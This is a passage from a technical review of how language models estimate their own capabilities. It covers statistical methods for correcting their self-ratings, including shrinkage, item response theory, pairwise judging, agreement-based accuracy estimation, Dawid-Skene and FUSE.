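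This explanation is incomplete because self-prediction with the exact items also works one item at a time. The model predicts its behaviour on each of up to 20 items, and the researchers average the predictions. The model could in principle simulate its response to every item, yet its predictions were no better than those from the generic-subject question. One likely reason is lack of training, since Binder and colleagues' models also showed little ability before they were trained. Another is that many items involve several turns of conversation or require judging whether an answer is correct, which is harder than identifying a text character.

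Some evidence suggests that models simulate themselves even when not asked to. In an early part of the study, Blandfort and Pawar gave models the Capability questions and asked them to predict a different, named model. The answers fitted the model that gave them (0.28) better than the model they were supposed to describe (0.21). Reading a question seems to start the model's own attempt at it, which then influences the forecast, whichever model the question names. This would make the generic-subject question a less neutral control than it appears, because its answers might also contain some self-knowledge. But the effect was mostly absent from the final test data, where answers fitted other models almost as well as the model that gave them.

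This suggests that when a model sees a particular task and estimates how well it will do, the estimate can contain a little information about that model. A rating of general skill based on a description probably contains much less. To check this for a particular model, a developer can ask it the same question about capable AI agents in general and compare both sets of answers with the model's actual results.

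### Where generic self-descriptions may come from

If a model's answers about itself are not based on information about that model, they must have another source, which Blandfort and Pawar suggest is text about AI assistants. Models are trained on a great deal of such text, and the usual training does not reward a model for tracking its own tendencies. A model asked about itself would then describe, in the first person, the kind of system that the text describes.

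Several findings fit this. The models gave stable self-reports when the researchers repeated the questions, so the answers were not random. Among the smaller models, self-reports about Capability correlated with one another at 0.38 but with the models' own results at only 0.12. Using the names the companies gave their models did not help. When six models predicted each named model's accuracy from a description, they predicted their own accuracy about as well (0.16) as one another's (0.15), and all five other models predicted Llama 3.3's accuracy better than it did.

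But these findings show only that the models describe themselves in similar ways, which could have other causes. Developers train their assistants in similar ways, including to deny bad intentions, and any competent reader can see that some questions are harder than others. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that text about AI plays a role, but they did not test this interpretation. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on different descriptions of AI assistants, then check whether their self-descriptions changed accordingly while their abilities stayed the same.

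If the explanation is right, self-descriptions might also be out of date. What a model learns about AI comes mostly from text about earlier systems, so a new model might describe something older and weaker than itself. There is a hint of this in the Capability results. When models worked from a description, they put their own accuracy 8 points too low and that of AI agents in general 15 points too low. When they could see the questions, both estimates were too high, by 7 and 5 points. The models may have relied on an outdated general picture until they had a concrete question to read, but they may also have just been cautious about a vague question.

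The larger models' predictions also fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a general description of AI assistants would fit both groups, and because correlations don't measure whether the predicted level is too low. Stronger evidence would be new models' estimates matching the measured scores of models from a year or two earlier, and rising when the training text became more recent.

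An outdated self-image can't be the main influence on models' estimates for particular tasks. It should make models underestimate themselves, but every model in the programming and terminal experiments overestimated its success.

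## Correcting a self-rating with results from other models

If most models overestimate their success on programming tasks by 20 points, a developer can subtract 20 points from a new model's estimate before testing it. This assumes that the new model's estimate is wrong in the same way as earlier models' estimates. The simplest corrections need only other models' self-ratings. Others also need those models' test results, sometimes question by question.

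### Standardising within a pool

A self-rating of 9 out of 10 means little if every model gives itself a 9. Standardising expresses a rating by its distance from the pool's average:

z = (rating − average rating in the pool) / standard deviation of ratings in the pool

If the models' self-ratings average 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a self-rating of 9 gives z = 2. Using z instead of the raw rating removes any generosity that all the models share. But a model with z = 2 could be unusually able or unusually generous to itself, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

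A questionnaire study shows that a standardised self-description may reveal little. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 25 models rate their own conduct, not their ability, on 300 items, 30 times each. The answers formed five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Then 151 people rated the same traits in samples of the models' replies to everyday requests.

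Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model (z = −1.98), but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself a little below average (z = −0.32), while people rated it far above average (z = 1.92). Across the five traits, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings averaged only 0.09.

The human ratings were noisy, so even perfect self-descriptions could have correlated with them at no more than 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. Noise therefore explains only part of the result. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but 25 models are too few to rule out chance.

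Standardising cannot improve these correlations, because it only shifts and stretches the ratings. But a correlation does show how far to trust a z-score. If r is the correlation between self-ratings and measured results, the best linear prediction is

predicted z of the result = r × z of the self-rating.

With a correlation of r = 0.40 between self-ratings and results, a model that rates itself two standard deviations above average should have results 0.8 standard deviations above average. For guardedness, r was −0.14, so Claude's self-rating of −1.98 standard deviations predicts a result of +0.28, which is close to average.

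The choice of measured results also matters. Contreras found that self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A developer who used only the first figure would trust the self-descriptions too much.

### Fitting a line to measured results

Once the other models have taken a test, a developer can translate ratings into expected scores with a fitted line:

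predicted score = intercept + slope × rating

Suppose that models rating themselves 6, 7 and 8 scored 50, 58 and 66. The line through these points has a slope of 8 and an intercept of 2, so a model that rates itself 9 should score 74.

The correction works less well on real data. The next table shows the TBLite results from the terminal experiments by Suvarna and colleagues, with each model's estimate corrected by subtracting the average overestimate of the other two.

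| Model | Actual success rate | Original estimate | Corrected estimate | Original error | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 56% | +13 | −17 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 52% | +22 | −4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 63% | +38 | +20 |

The correction improves the estimates for both small models but worsens the estimate for the strongest model. A line fitted to the two small models would be even less accurate, because the one with the higher estimate solved fewer tasks. The line therefore slopes downward and predicts a success rate of about 16% for GLM-5.2.

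Two models are too few to fit a line. Adding more would help little if their estimates were all this close together, because small errors in the estimates would still change the slope a lot.

Predicting each known model from the others, as in the table, is called leave-one-out testing. It lets a developer test a correction before applying it to a new model, but it can make the correction look too good if the new model differs from all the known ones.

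Fitting a single line also assumes that all models use the rating scale in the same way. If one model's self-ratings are generous and another's are strict, the line averages the two and may fit neither.

### A common scale for models and questions

Raw scores are hard to compare when models have answered different questions. Item response theory, which comes from the design of human exams, solves this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions on one scale. Its one-parameter version is

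P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d))),

where θ is the model's ability and d the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%.

A new model that answers anchor items of known difficulty gets a place on the same scale as the older models, even if the rest of its test was different. If it solves half of the anchors with difficulty 1, its ability is about 1.

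Self-estimates fit on the scale too. If a model gives itself a probability p of solving a question of difficulty d, it is claiming an ability of

θ = d + ln(p / (1 − p)).

If a model predicts that it will solve 80% of the anchors with difficulty 1, its implied ability is 1 + 1.39 = 2.39. If it solves only half of them, it has overestimated its ability by 1.39 units. For a model that hasn't answered any anchors, an evaluator could instead use the average overestimate of other models.

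Subtracting 1.39 from the log-odds turns an estimate of 95% into 83%, 80% into 50%, and 30% into 10%. Unlike a fixed deduction in percentage points, this correction cannot produce a negative probability.

The one-parameter formula assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for every model. This is roughly true of the exam subjects that Blandfort and Pawar tested, but not of their airline test, where a common scale of difficulty would be of little use.

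If a model solves every anchor item, its score sets a lower limit on its ability but no upper limit. Developers then need harder questions, or some other evidence from the questions they have.

### Anchoring vignettes

Item response theory makes results comparable, but a self-rating of 8 can still mean different things from different models. Survey researchers have the same problem with people. Of two people in equally good health, one may call their health "fair" and the other "excellent" because their standards differ. Researchers address this with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in how they rate them show differences in standards.

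The same method could be used with language models. In this invented example, two models rate three described programming systems and then themselves.

| What the model rates | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| A system that fixes one-line bugs | 6 | 3 |
| A system that fixes bugs across several files | 8 | 5 |
| A system that builds whole applications | 9 | 8 |
| Itself | 8 | 6 |

Model X gives itself the higher number but rates itself level with the second system. Model Y rates itself above the second system and below the third, so its self-rating implies more ability than Model X's.

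A model can place itself among a set of descriptions as long as they have a clear order, even if no one has measured their difficulty. This gives the model a position between descriptions, not a score. To predict a score from that position, a developer needs results from other models that placed themselves there.

Vignettes depend on two assumptions. Response consistency means that a model applies the same standard to itself as to the described systems. Vignette equivalence means that all models understand a description as the same level of ability.

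Blandfort and Pawar found a first-person bias, and Pombal and colleagues found self-preference. Both findings are reasons to doubt the first assumption. If a model rates itself more generously than it rates the vignettes, its position among them will be too high.

The second assumption may fail for weak models, whose estimates of how hard it is to build a whole application may be inaccurate. Vignettes are also uninformative if a model gives everything the same rating. The ratings in the study by Ghosh and colleagues were uniformly high, so this is a real risk.

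### Shrinkage towards the population mean

Even after a developer subtracts the average overestimate, a single self-estimate may still be far off. Shrinkage deals with this by moving the estimate towards the average result of the reference population:

corrected estimate = m + w × (e − m), with w = v_p / (v_p + v_e)

Here m is the average result of the reference models, and e is the self-estimate after subtracting the average overestimate. The variance of results between reference models is v_p, and the variance of the remaining errors in self-estimates is v_e. The weight w is smaller when the self-estimates are noisier.

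Suppose that the reference models average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10. Their self-estimates are 20 points too high on average, and the remaining errors have a standard deviation of 15. The weight is then 100 / (100 + 225) = 0.31. If a new model says 90, subtracting 20 gives 70, and the corrected estimate is

60 + 0.31 × (70 − 60) = 63.

For models that really come from this population, the typical (root-mean-square) errors are as follows.

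| Prediction | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Self-estimate as given | 25 |
| Self-estimate minus 20 | 15 |
| Population average, ignoring the self-estimate | 10 |
| Shrinkage | 8.3 |

Most of the improvement comes from knowing the population. The self-estimate only reduces the typical error from 10 points to 8.3.

Suppose the new model belongs to a stronger generation and would score 85. The corrected estimate of 63 is 22 points too low, while the original 90 was only 5 points too high. If results follow a normal distribution, only about one in 160 models in the old population would score 85 or more, so the formula attributes most of the high self-estimate to error.

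A more accurate population average would reduce the error. If the developer had good reason to expect the new generation to average 80, the same formula would give 77, which is 8 points too low. But that expectation has to come from other evidence, such as the rate of improvement over earlier generations.

The average overestimate may also shrink as models get stronger. A model that would score 85 out of 100 can't overestimate itself by 20 points, because it would have to predict 105. A deduction learned from weaker models is therefore likely to be too large for very strong ones.

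### Using the answers to a saturated benchmark

Scores on a saturated benchmark can't separate the leading models, but the models' answers might. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this idea on past models. The researchers used the seven or eight models from one half-year as references for eight models from the next. The main test covered 16 newer models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

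A question counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models had all solved it. The prediction methods received only transcripts of correct solutions to saturated questions. Each transcript recorded the full solution, including the model's reasoning and any commands it ran. The methods then predicted each new model's ability on the remaining, harder questions. This ability was measured with a version of item response theory that also accounts for guessing and for differences in how well questions separate stronger models from weaker ones.

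The baseline prediction was the average ability of the reference models. The most successful method was pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two correct solutions to the same question and guesses which came from the more capable model. It compares every pair in both orders because judges can favour the solution they read first.

These choices become an ability estimate in two steps. First, the researchers compare reference models with one another to learn how strongly the judge responds to known differences in ability:

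log-odds of preferring r over r′ = k × (θ_r − θ_r′)

Then they compare the new model with each reference model and apply the same k:

estimated ability = θ_r + log-odds of preferring the new model / k

Suppose the judge prefers the new model over a reference model in 29 of 38 comparisons. After adding one to both the wins and the losses to avoid infinite values, the log-odds are ln(30/10) = 1.10. If k is 2, dividing by k puts the new model's ability 0.55 units above the reference model's. The final estimate averages many such results and shrinks that average towards the average of the reference models.

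Pairwise judging had an average squared error of 0.26, 5.3 times lower than the baseline's 1.37. Because these errors are squared, the typical error fell by a factor of only 2.3, from about 1.17 units to 0.51. In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between subject areas, the estimated reduction in squared error was a factor of about 2.4, with wide uncertainty. The improvement was clearest in coding and cybersecurity.

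Absolute scoring is closer to an ordinary self-rating. The judge read one solution at a time and rated the model's capability from 1 to 10. The researchers then used the reference models to fit a line that predicts ability from the average rating. The squared error fell only to 1.01, which was a statistically significant reduction. But on the study's main test, which also penalises misplaced certainty, absolute scoring was not significantly better than the baseline.

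The two methods gave different results on one physics question, which the small model gpt-oss-20b and the much more capable GLM-5.2 both solved. The judge gave each solution a 6, but when it compared them directly, it preferred GLM-5.2's, whichever solution it saw first, because it included a full derivation. A judge can still prefer the more capable model for a poor reason, since this one overlooked a mistake in that derivation.

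In both methods, a separate judge rated the models. The results suggest that developers should ask for comparisons with known models instead of a number out of ten. But an outside judge seems safer than a model that compares its own work with that of others, because Pombal and colleagues found strong self-preference in such comparisons.

Pairwise judging had a smaller advantage over the baseline when the researchers defined saturation more strictly, counting a question as saturated only if every reference model and every new model solved it. Its squared error rose from 19% of the baseline's to 49%. In science, it was 118% under the stricter definition, so the baseline did better, although the uncertainty was large. The method therefore works less well on a benchmark that even weak models have mastered.

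### The first reasoning models

The clearest failure came in early 2025 with the first reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Pairwise judges underestimated the mathematical ability of all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The judges' average squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for three conventional models from the same half-year.

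Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error to 3.37, though this could be due to chance. The error was still much larger than for the conventional models, so the extra text alone does not seem to explain the failure. None of the reference models worked the way the new kind of model does, and the relationship between a solution and the model's ability had changed.

A method based on countable features, such as the length of a solution and the number of expressions of doubt, failed far more badly. Its squared error in mathematics reached 578 in that half-year, against 3.4 for the baseline. This was probably because the new models' solutions were much longer than those the researchers had used to fit the method, so it had to extrapolate. Predicting the population average for every model would have been much safer.

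### Learning from several models' records

A model's past answers, marked right or wrong, contain more information than its average score. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, used such records to train another model to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. It makes this estimate after the answer is written, based on the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it.

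Before building it, the researchers tested whether a model is the best predictor of its own success. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's results on MMLU, the set of exam questions that Blandfort and Pawar used for Capability. When they saw only the questions, the two models predicted either model's results about equally well. When they also saw the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's results better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers.

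The general predictor was a small model, Qwen3-8B, trained on the records of eight models. The researchers also trained separate predictors, each on the records of one model. On average over the eight models, the general predictor was 2.2 points more accurate than these predictors, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. It also predicted Qwen3-8B's success better than a version of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own records, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835.

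The next table covers two models whose records were not in the general predictor's training data. P(True) is the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct.

| Predictor | Phi-3-mini: calibration error | Phi-3-mini: AUROC | Qwen3-32B: calibration error | Qwen3-32B: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own P(True) | 0.042 | 0.643 | 0.074 | 0.861 |
| Predictor trained on that model | 0.026 | 0.853 | 0.022 | 0.876 |
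| General predictor | 0.017 | 0.876 | 0.029 | 0.877 |

For Phi-3-mini, a general predictor trained without the model's record did better than one trained only on that record. For Qwen3-32B, the two did about equally well. The general predictor was trained on eight sets of records instead of one, so some of its lead may come from having more data.

The general predictor can improve discrimination because it examines each question and answer, unlike a rule that only shifts or stretches a model's estimates. It is partly a grader, and much of its success may come from its ability to identify the right answers. Xiao and colleagues tested a version that received only the question and the chosen option, with or without the name of the answering model. Its accuracy was 78.9% with the name and 76.3% without it. The name therefore helped, but most of the predictor's success did not depend on it.

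The predictor transferred less well to another set of questions than to another model. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the predictor trained on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.896, as good as that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA. It still separated likely successes from likely failures, but its probabilities were less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.105 compared with 0.023 for the predictor trained on TriviaQA. Recalibrating it on only 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

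### Forecasting scores from a task description

No other model has taken a new test, so there is no population average to use. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) investigated in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* whether a language model can forecast scores from a written description alone. They collected 2,290 published results of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and wrote descriptions of the tests that left out their names and any scores. GPT-5 and several other models then predicted the results on a scale from 0 to 100.

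GPT-5's forecasts missed by 14.7 points on average for results from 2023 and 2024, and by 14.8 points for those from 2025. Forecasting the average score every time would have given errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points, respectively. The 2025 papers appeared after GPT-5's training data ended, so the similar error suggests that it did not just recall published scores. In a small comparison, seven doctoral students missed by 19.6 points on average.

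The forecasts were more useful for ranking results than for predicting exact scores. When two results differed only in which part of a test they came from, GPT-5 picked the higher one far more often than chance, and even more often when the gap was large.

Although these are forecasts about older models and not self-estimates, a forecast could replace the missing average in the shrinkage formula. If the errors are normally distributed, an average miss of 14.8 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18.5. In the earlier example, the weight on the self-estimate would then rise from 0.31 to 0.60, because the forecast is less informative about the new model than a set of comparable test results would be. A forecast for GPT-4o would also be too low for a much stronger model, so the developer would have to add the expected progress since GPT-4o.

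### Subgroups that an average hides

A correction that is right on average can still be wrong for every kind of question. Suppose that, after correction, a model is 70% confident in all its answers, but 90% of its answers about famous people are correct and only 50% of those about obscure people are. If half of the questions are about each group, the model looks perfectly calibrated overall, but it is underconfident by 20 points about famous people and overconfident by 20 points about obscure people.

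Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found this problem in real models. They asked Mistral-7B for people's birth dates and estimated its confidence from the consistency of repeated answers. The estimates were close to the actual success rates overall and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but far off for almost all Indian and Chinese people. They were generally better for well-known people than for obscure ones.

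The researchers measured the problem by splitting the Brier score differently from the earlier formula:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

Grouping loss is the average squared difference between the true chance of success on each question and the average success rate of all questions with the same stated confidence. In the example above, it is 0.2² = 0.04, although the calibration loss is zero. Ordinary recalibration cannot remove grouping loss, because it gives all questions with the same stated confidence the same new value.

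Chen and colleagues therefore had a program sort the questions into eight groups by the model's internal representation of each one, and recalibrated each group separately. This lowered the Brier score by from less than 1% to 22% compared with ordinary recalibration, depending on the model, the type of question and the method of estimating confidence. The gains came from questions about people, companies and songs. The method had no advantage on two sets of open-ended questions, and it needs enough marked answers in every group.

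The more recent test by Woo and colleagues checks confidence in each subject area separately, which detects the same problem but does not correct it. When corrections are based on other models, the models themselves can be the subgroups. In the terminal study, for example, subtracting the same amount from every model's self-rating would have suited only Tmax-9B.

### Conditions for a useful correction

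The reference models should resemble the new one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tested this by predicting the scientific ability of models from early 2026 with progressively older references. The squared error of pairwise judging was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023. Using the average of the late-2025 models as the prediction gave an error of 0.45, slightly better than pairwise judging with references half a year older.

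Errors were larger for models two half-years away from the references than for those one half-year away (0.59 against 0.14), and it made no clear difference whether the models were older or newer than the references. In a separate test, the researchers removed either the strongest or the weakest reference models, and removing the strongest did much more harm. A developer with a limited budget should therefore test recent, strong models first.

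But testing only the very best models would leave too little spread in ability. If the standard deviation in the shrinkage example were 2 points instead of 10, the weight on the self-estimate would fall from 0.31 to 0.02. Nearly every new model's corrected estimate would then be about the average of the reference models, whatever its self-estimate. Pairwise judging also requires spread, because comparisons between equally able models can't be used to measure how the judge responds to differences in ability.

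The reference results should also come from the same family of tasks. Transcripts from coding tasks predicted cybersecurity ability well, and vice versa. But when used to predict coding ability, mathematics transcripts gave 18 times the error of coding transcripts, and science transcripts gave 11 times the error. Coding and cybersecurity transcripts did predict ability in mathematics and science, so a correction may transfer from one family of tasks to another but not back.

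Finally, all the models have to use the rating scale in the same way. This is easier when one outside judge rates every model, although the judge's standards may still change with the style of the answers. With self-ratings, each model is its own rater, and small changes to the question can alter the ratings. When Contreras measured the same traits with direct statements and with short scenarios, the two formats ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07). Self-ratings can also change with what comes before the question, as Qwen3-30B's self-efficacy total did in the study by Jackson and colleagues. A correction should therefore be used only with the wording, scale and sequence of questions it was learned from.

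## Correcting a self-rating with peers' answers when there is no answer key

Most of the corrections so far require someone to mark other models' answers, which may be impossible for a research plan or a piece of legal advice. A developer can still use a peer signal, which is information from other models' answers or judgments that requires no answer key. Under strict assumptions, the developer can work out each model's accuracy from how much the models agree, then compare it with what the model claimed.

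### How agreement reveals accuracy

Suppose that three models answer the same yes-or-no questions. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one model doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Each model also errs equally often whether the correct answer is yes or no. Two models then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. This becomes simpler on a scale where guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 1. Let d = 2 × accuracy − 1 for each model and c = 2 × agreement − 1 for each pair. Then

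c₁₂ = d₁ × d₂.

A single pair isn't enough, because many combinations of d₁ and d₂ have the same product. Three models form three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies:

d₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃).

Suppose that models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of c are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so d₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, d₂ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and d₃ = 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. The accuracies are therefore 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. If model 3 had estimated its own accuracy at 85%, its estimate would be 15 points too high.

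For the same precision, this method needs more questions than marking the answers would. With 100 questions, the standard error of model 1's estimated accuracy would be about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 if someone marked its answers.

A bigger problem is that the same agreement rates fit a second solution, because changing the sign of every d leaves every product the same. Models with accuracies of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 would also agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions, and adding more questions would not distinguish the two cases. The usual fix is to assume that most of the models do better than chance, which is reasonable for ordinary exam questions but not for questions that nearly everyone gets wrong.

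Shared errors are harder to rule out, and they make overconfident models look better calibrated than they are. Suppose the three models' true accuracies are still 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, but they make some of their mistakes together, which raises each agreement by 0.08. The values of c become 0.64, 0.48 and 0.40, and the formula gives accuracies of about 0.94, 0.87 and 0.77. Model 3's estimate of 85% then looks 8 points too high instead of 15.

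Comparing only three models can't reveal this problem, because the inflated accuracies fit the three agreements exactly. A fourth model allows a check, because if errors are independent, c₁₂ × c₃₄ has to equal c₁₃ × c₂₄, since both are the product of all four d values. A clear mismatch is evidence of shared errors, but a match doesn't prove independence. Suppose that each question has a popular answer, which is correct 80% of the time, and that every model independently gives the popular answer 90% of the time. The models pass the check, and the method estimates their accuracy at 90%, which is how often they give the popular answer. Each model's true accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%.

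### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

The formula above requires yes-or-no questions and equal error rates for both answers. An algorithm that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 drops both requirements. For yes-or-no questions, it works as follows:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a provisional answer key.
2. Compare each model with this key. Calculate how often the model says yes when the key says yes, and how often it says no when the key says no. Also calculate the share of questions whose answer is yes.
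3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that the answer to each question is yes. For this, multiply the overall share of yes by each model's probability of giving the reply it gave if the answer is yes. Do the same for no, and compare the two products.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities as the new key, so that a question with an 80% probability of yes counts as 0.8 of a yes and 0.2 of a no. Stop when the numbers no longer change.

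Suppose that half of the answers are yes and the models have accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. On one question, model 1 says yes and the other two say no. The product for yes is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.027, and the product for no is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.028. The probability of yes is therefore 49%, despite the two-to-one vote for no. This is because the algorithm weights each model's answer by its estimated accuracy instead of counting all answers equally, as a majority vote does.

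The algorithm's final error rates can be used to check each model's self-estimate, but the algorithm relies on the same two assumptions as the simple formula. Because it starts from the majority answer, it usually reaches the solution in which most models beat chance, which is wrong if they don't. It also multiplies the models' probabilities, which assumes that their errors are independent. If models 2 and 3 always gave the same answer, the algorithm would count that answer twice.

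### How often models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used results from two public leaderboards to test how realistic it is to assume that models make errors independently. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random picking among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, 349 models answered questions that mostly had ten options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

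Random picking is a weak baseline, because models are more likely to choose some wrong options than others. But when many models tend to choose the same wrong options, their errors are dependent, so the results are just as worrying for methods based on agreement.

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. On the second, sharing a base architecture added another 8 points. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company. On the first leaderboard, their regression predicts that two models of average accuracy will give the same answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, it predicts 74%.

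Companies probably reuse training data and methods across their models, which would explain why those models make the same mistakes. It is less clear why accurate models also share mistakes, since a regression shows only a correlation. Kim and colleagues say that newer models may be converging, and cite research that found similar internal representations in different models. Better models may also have stopped making the easy mistakes, so that they mainly miss questions with a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. With a faulty key, two strong models can both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

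A strong model's self-rating is hard to correct with peers' answers because the other strong models, which know enough to check it, are also the most likely to make the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also used single models as judges, which marked another model's answer as correct if it matched their own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated models more accurate than itself. The overrating occurs because the judge marks wrong answers as correct when it gave the same ones. Suppose the judge is 80% accurate, a weaker model is 60% accurate, and the weaker model misses every question that the judge misses. Both are then right on 60% of the questions and wrong on 20%. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge marks another 12% of the weaker model's answers as correct, and that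 model appears to be 72% accurate.

Now suppose the judge marks a model that is 90% accurate and misses only questions the judge also misses. The judge accepts the 80% of answers that both get right and the 6% where both give the same wrong answer, so the stronger model appears to be only 86% accurate. If that model correctly estimated its own accuracy at 90%, it would look overconfident.

### FUSE

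If errors are dependent, one approach is to look for the version of the data in which they are least dependent. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for verifiers, which are models that score whether a response is correct. One model writes 50 or 100 responses to a question, several verifiers score each response, and FUSE, without an answer key, picks the response most likely to be correct.

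The method starts from a more general form of the earlier formula. If verdicts count as +1 for "correct" and −1 for "incorrect", the covariance between two verifiers with independent errors is

covariance = (1 − b²) × d₁ × d₂,

where b is the share of correct responses minus the share of incorrect ones. Here d is the verifier's acceptance rate for correct responses minus its acceptance rate for incorrect ones. When half of the responses are correct, b is zero and the formula reduces to d₁ × d₂. When 90% are correct, two verifiers will often agree simply because "correct" is usually the right verdict, and using the covariance removes this effect.

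To find b, FUSE also measures how three verifiers vary together. Under independence, this three-way covariance is −2b × (1 − b²) × d₁ × d₂ × d₃. Dividing it by the covariance of verifiers 1 and 2 leaves −2b × d₃. This result should be the same for every pair combined with verifier 3, so differences between pairs indicate shared errors.

FUSE converts each verifier's score to a yes or no, choosing the cut-offs that make the differences in this check as small as possible. It then estimates each verifier's reliability, uses every group of three verifiers to calculate the probability that each response is correct, and averages these probabilities for each response. Finally, it trains a simple statistical model to predict correctness from the original scores, using the averaged probabilities in place of an answer key.

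The next table shows how often each method picked a correct response, in percent. Weaver is a rival method that received correct labels for 5% of the questions.

| Questions | Model that wrote the responses | Random pick | Highest average score | FUSE | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science questions) | Llama 3.3 70B | 42.9 | 60.1 | 66.8 | 66.4 |
| GPQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 47.1 |
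| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions in many fields) | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 52.1 | 51.4 | 54.3 | 51.2 |
| Mathematical olympiad problems | Qwen3-30B | 53.3 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 62.1 |

In ten settings with the two Llama models, FUSE always did better than picking the response with the highest average score. Against three methods that had some labels, it won 19 of 30 comparisons and tied one. An older method that assumes independence throughout did worse than the plain average in seven of the ten settings, and the Dawid-Skene algorithm did worse than FUSE in all ten. Independence is therefore too strong an assumption for these verifiers, but their agreement still helps identify correct responses.

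The gain over a random pick was only 2.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, where a leading model of the time wrote the responses. Peers seem to help least on questions at the limit of what any model can do, which is where a developer would most need their help.

FUSE could also be used to correct self-estimates. Its value of b implies a success rate of (1 + b)/2, which is what a self-estimate for that question is supposed to predict. But FUSE's success at picking responses doesn't show that this rate is accurate, because it only has to rank a correct response first, and it could do so even if all its probabilities were 20 points too high. The model under test should be left out of the panel, since many models grade their own work too generously.

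### The consistency ratio

*Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (Chen, Yin and Tsang, 2025) uses a much simpler signal for tasks in which a language model sorts texts into categories. It compares the model with a "student", a small program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists. The student is given labels for 5% of the texts. It puts each new text in the category whose five closest labelled examples are most similar to it on average.

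The language model labels each text twice, once on its own and once after seeing the student's label. A text counts as consistent if both of these labels match the student's, and the measure is

consistency ratio = number of consistent texts / number of inconsistent texts.

If 600 of 1,000 texts are consistent, the ratio is 600 / 400 = 1.5.

The researchers tested four older models on ten datasets. For each model, the correlation between the ratio and accuracy across the datasets was between 0.72 (Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 0.93 (GPT-3.5 Turbo). So the ratio is a good indicator of which kinds of text a model handles well, and a developer could use it to question a self-rating that is equally high for every kind. Part of the correlation probably arises because some datasets are hard for both the student and the model.

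The ratio was a poor guide to which model was best. It picked the most accurate model on six of the ten datasets, but it picked Gemini every time, so always choosing Gemini would have worked just as well. On the other four datasets, Gemini was between 0.2 and 7.8 points less accurate than the best model. The ratio also penalizes a model for being right where the student is wrong. Despite the paper's title, the method needs an answer key for the labelled examples.

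### Asking one model ten times

If no other models are available, a developer might ask one model to judge the same response ten times and treat the verdicts as if they came from ten peers. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how much these extra verdicts help. Seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether 250 human-labelled responses were correct, ten times each and with three different prompts.

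The ten verdicts were far from independent. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same response, N verdicts are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

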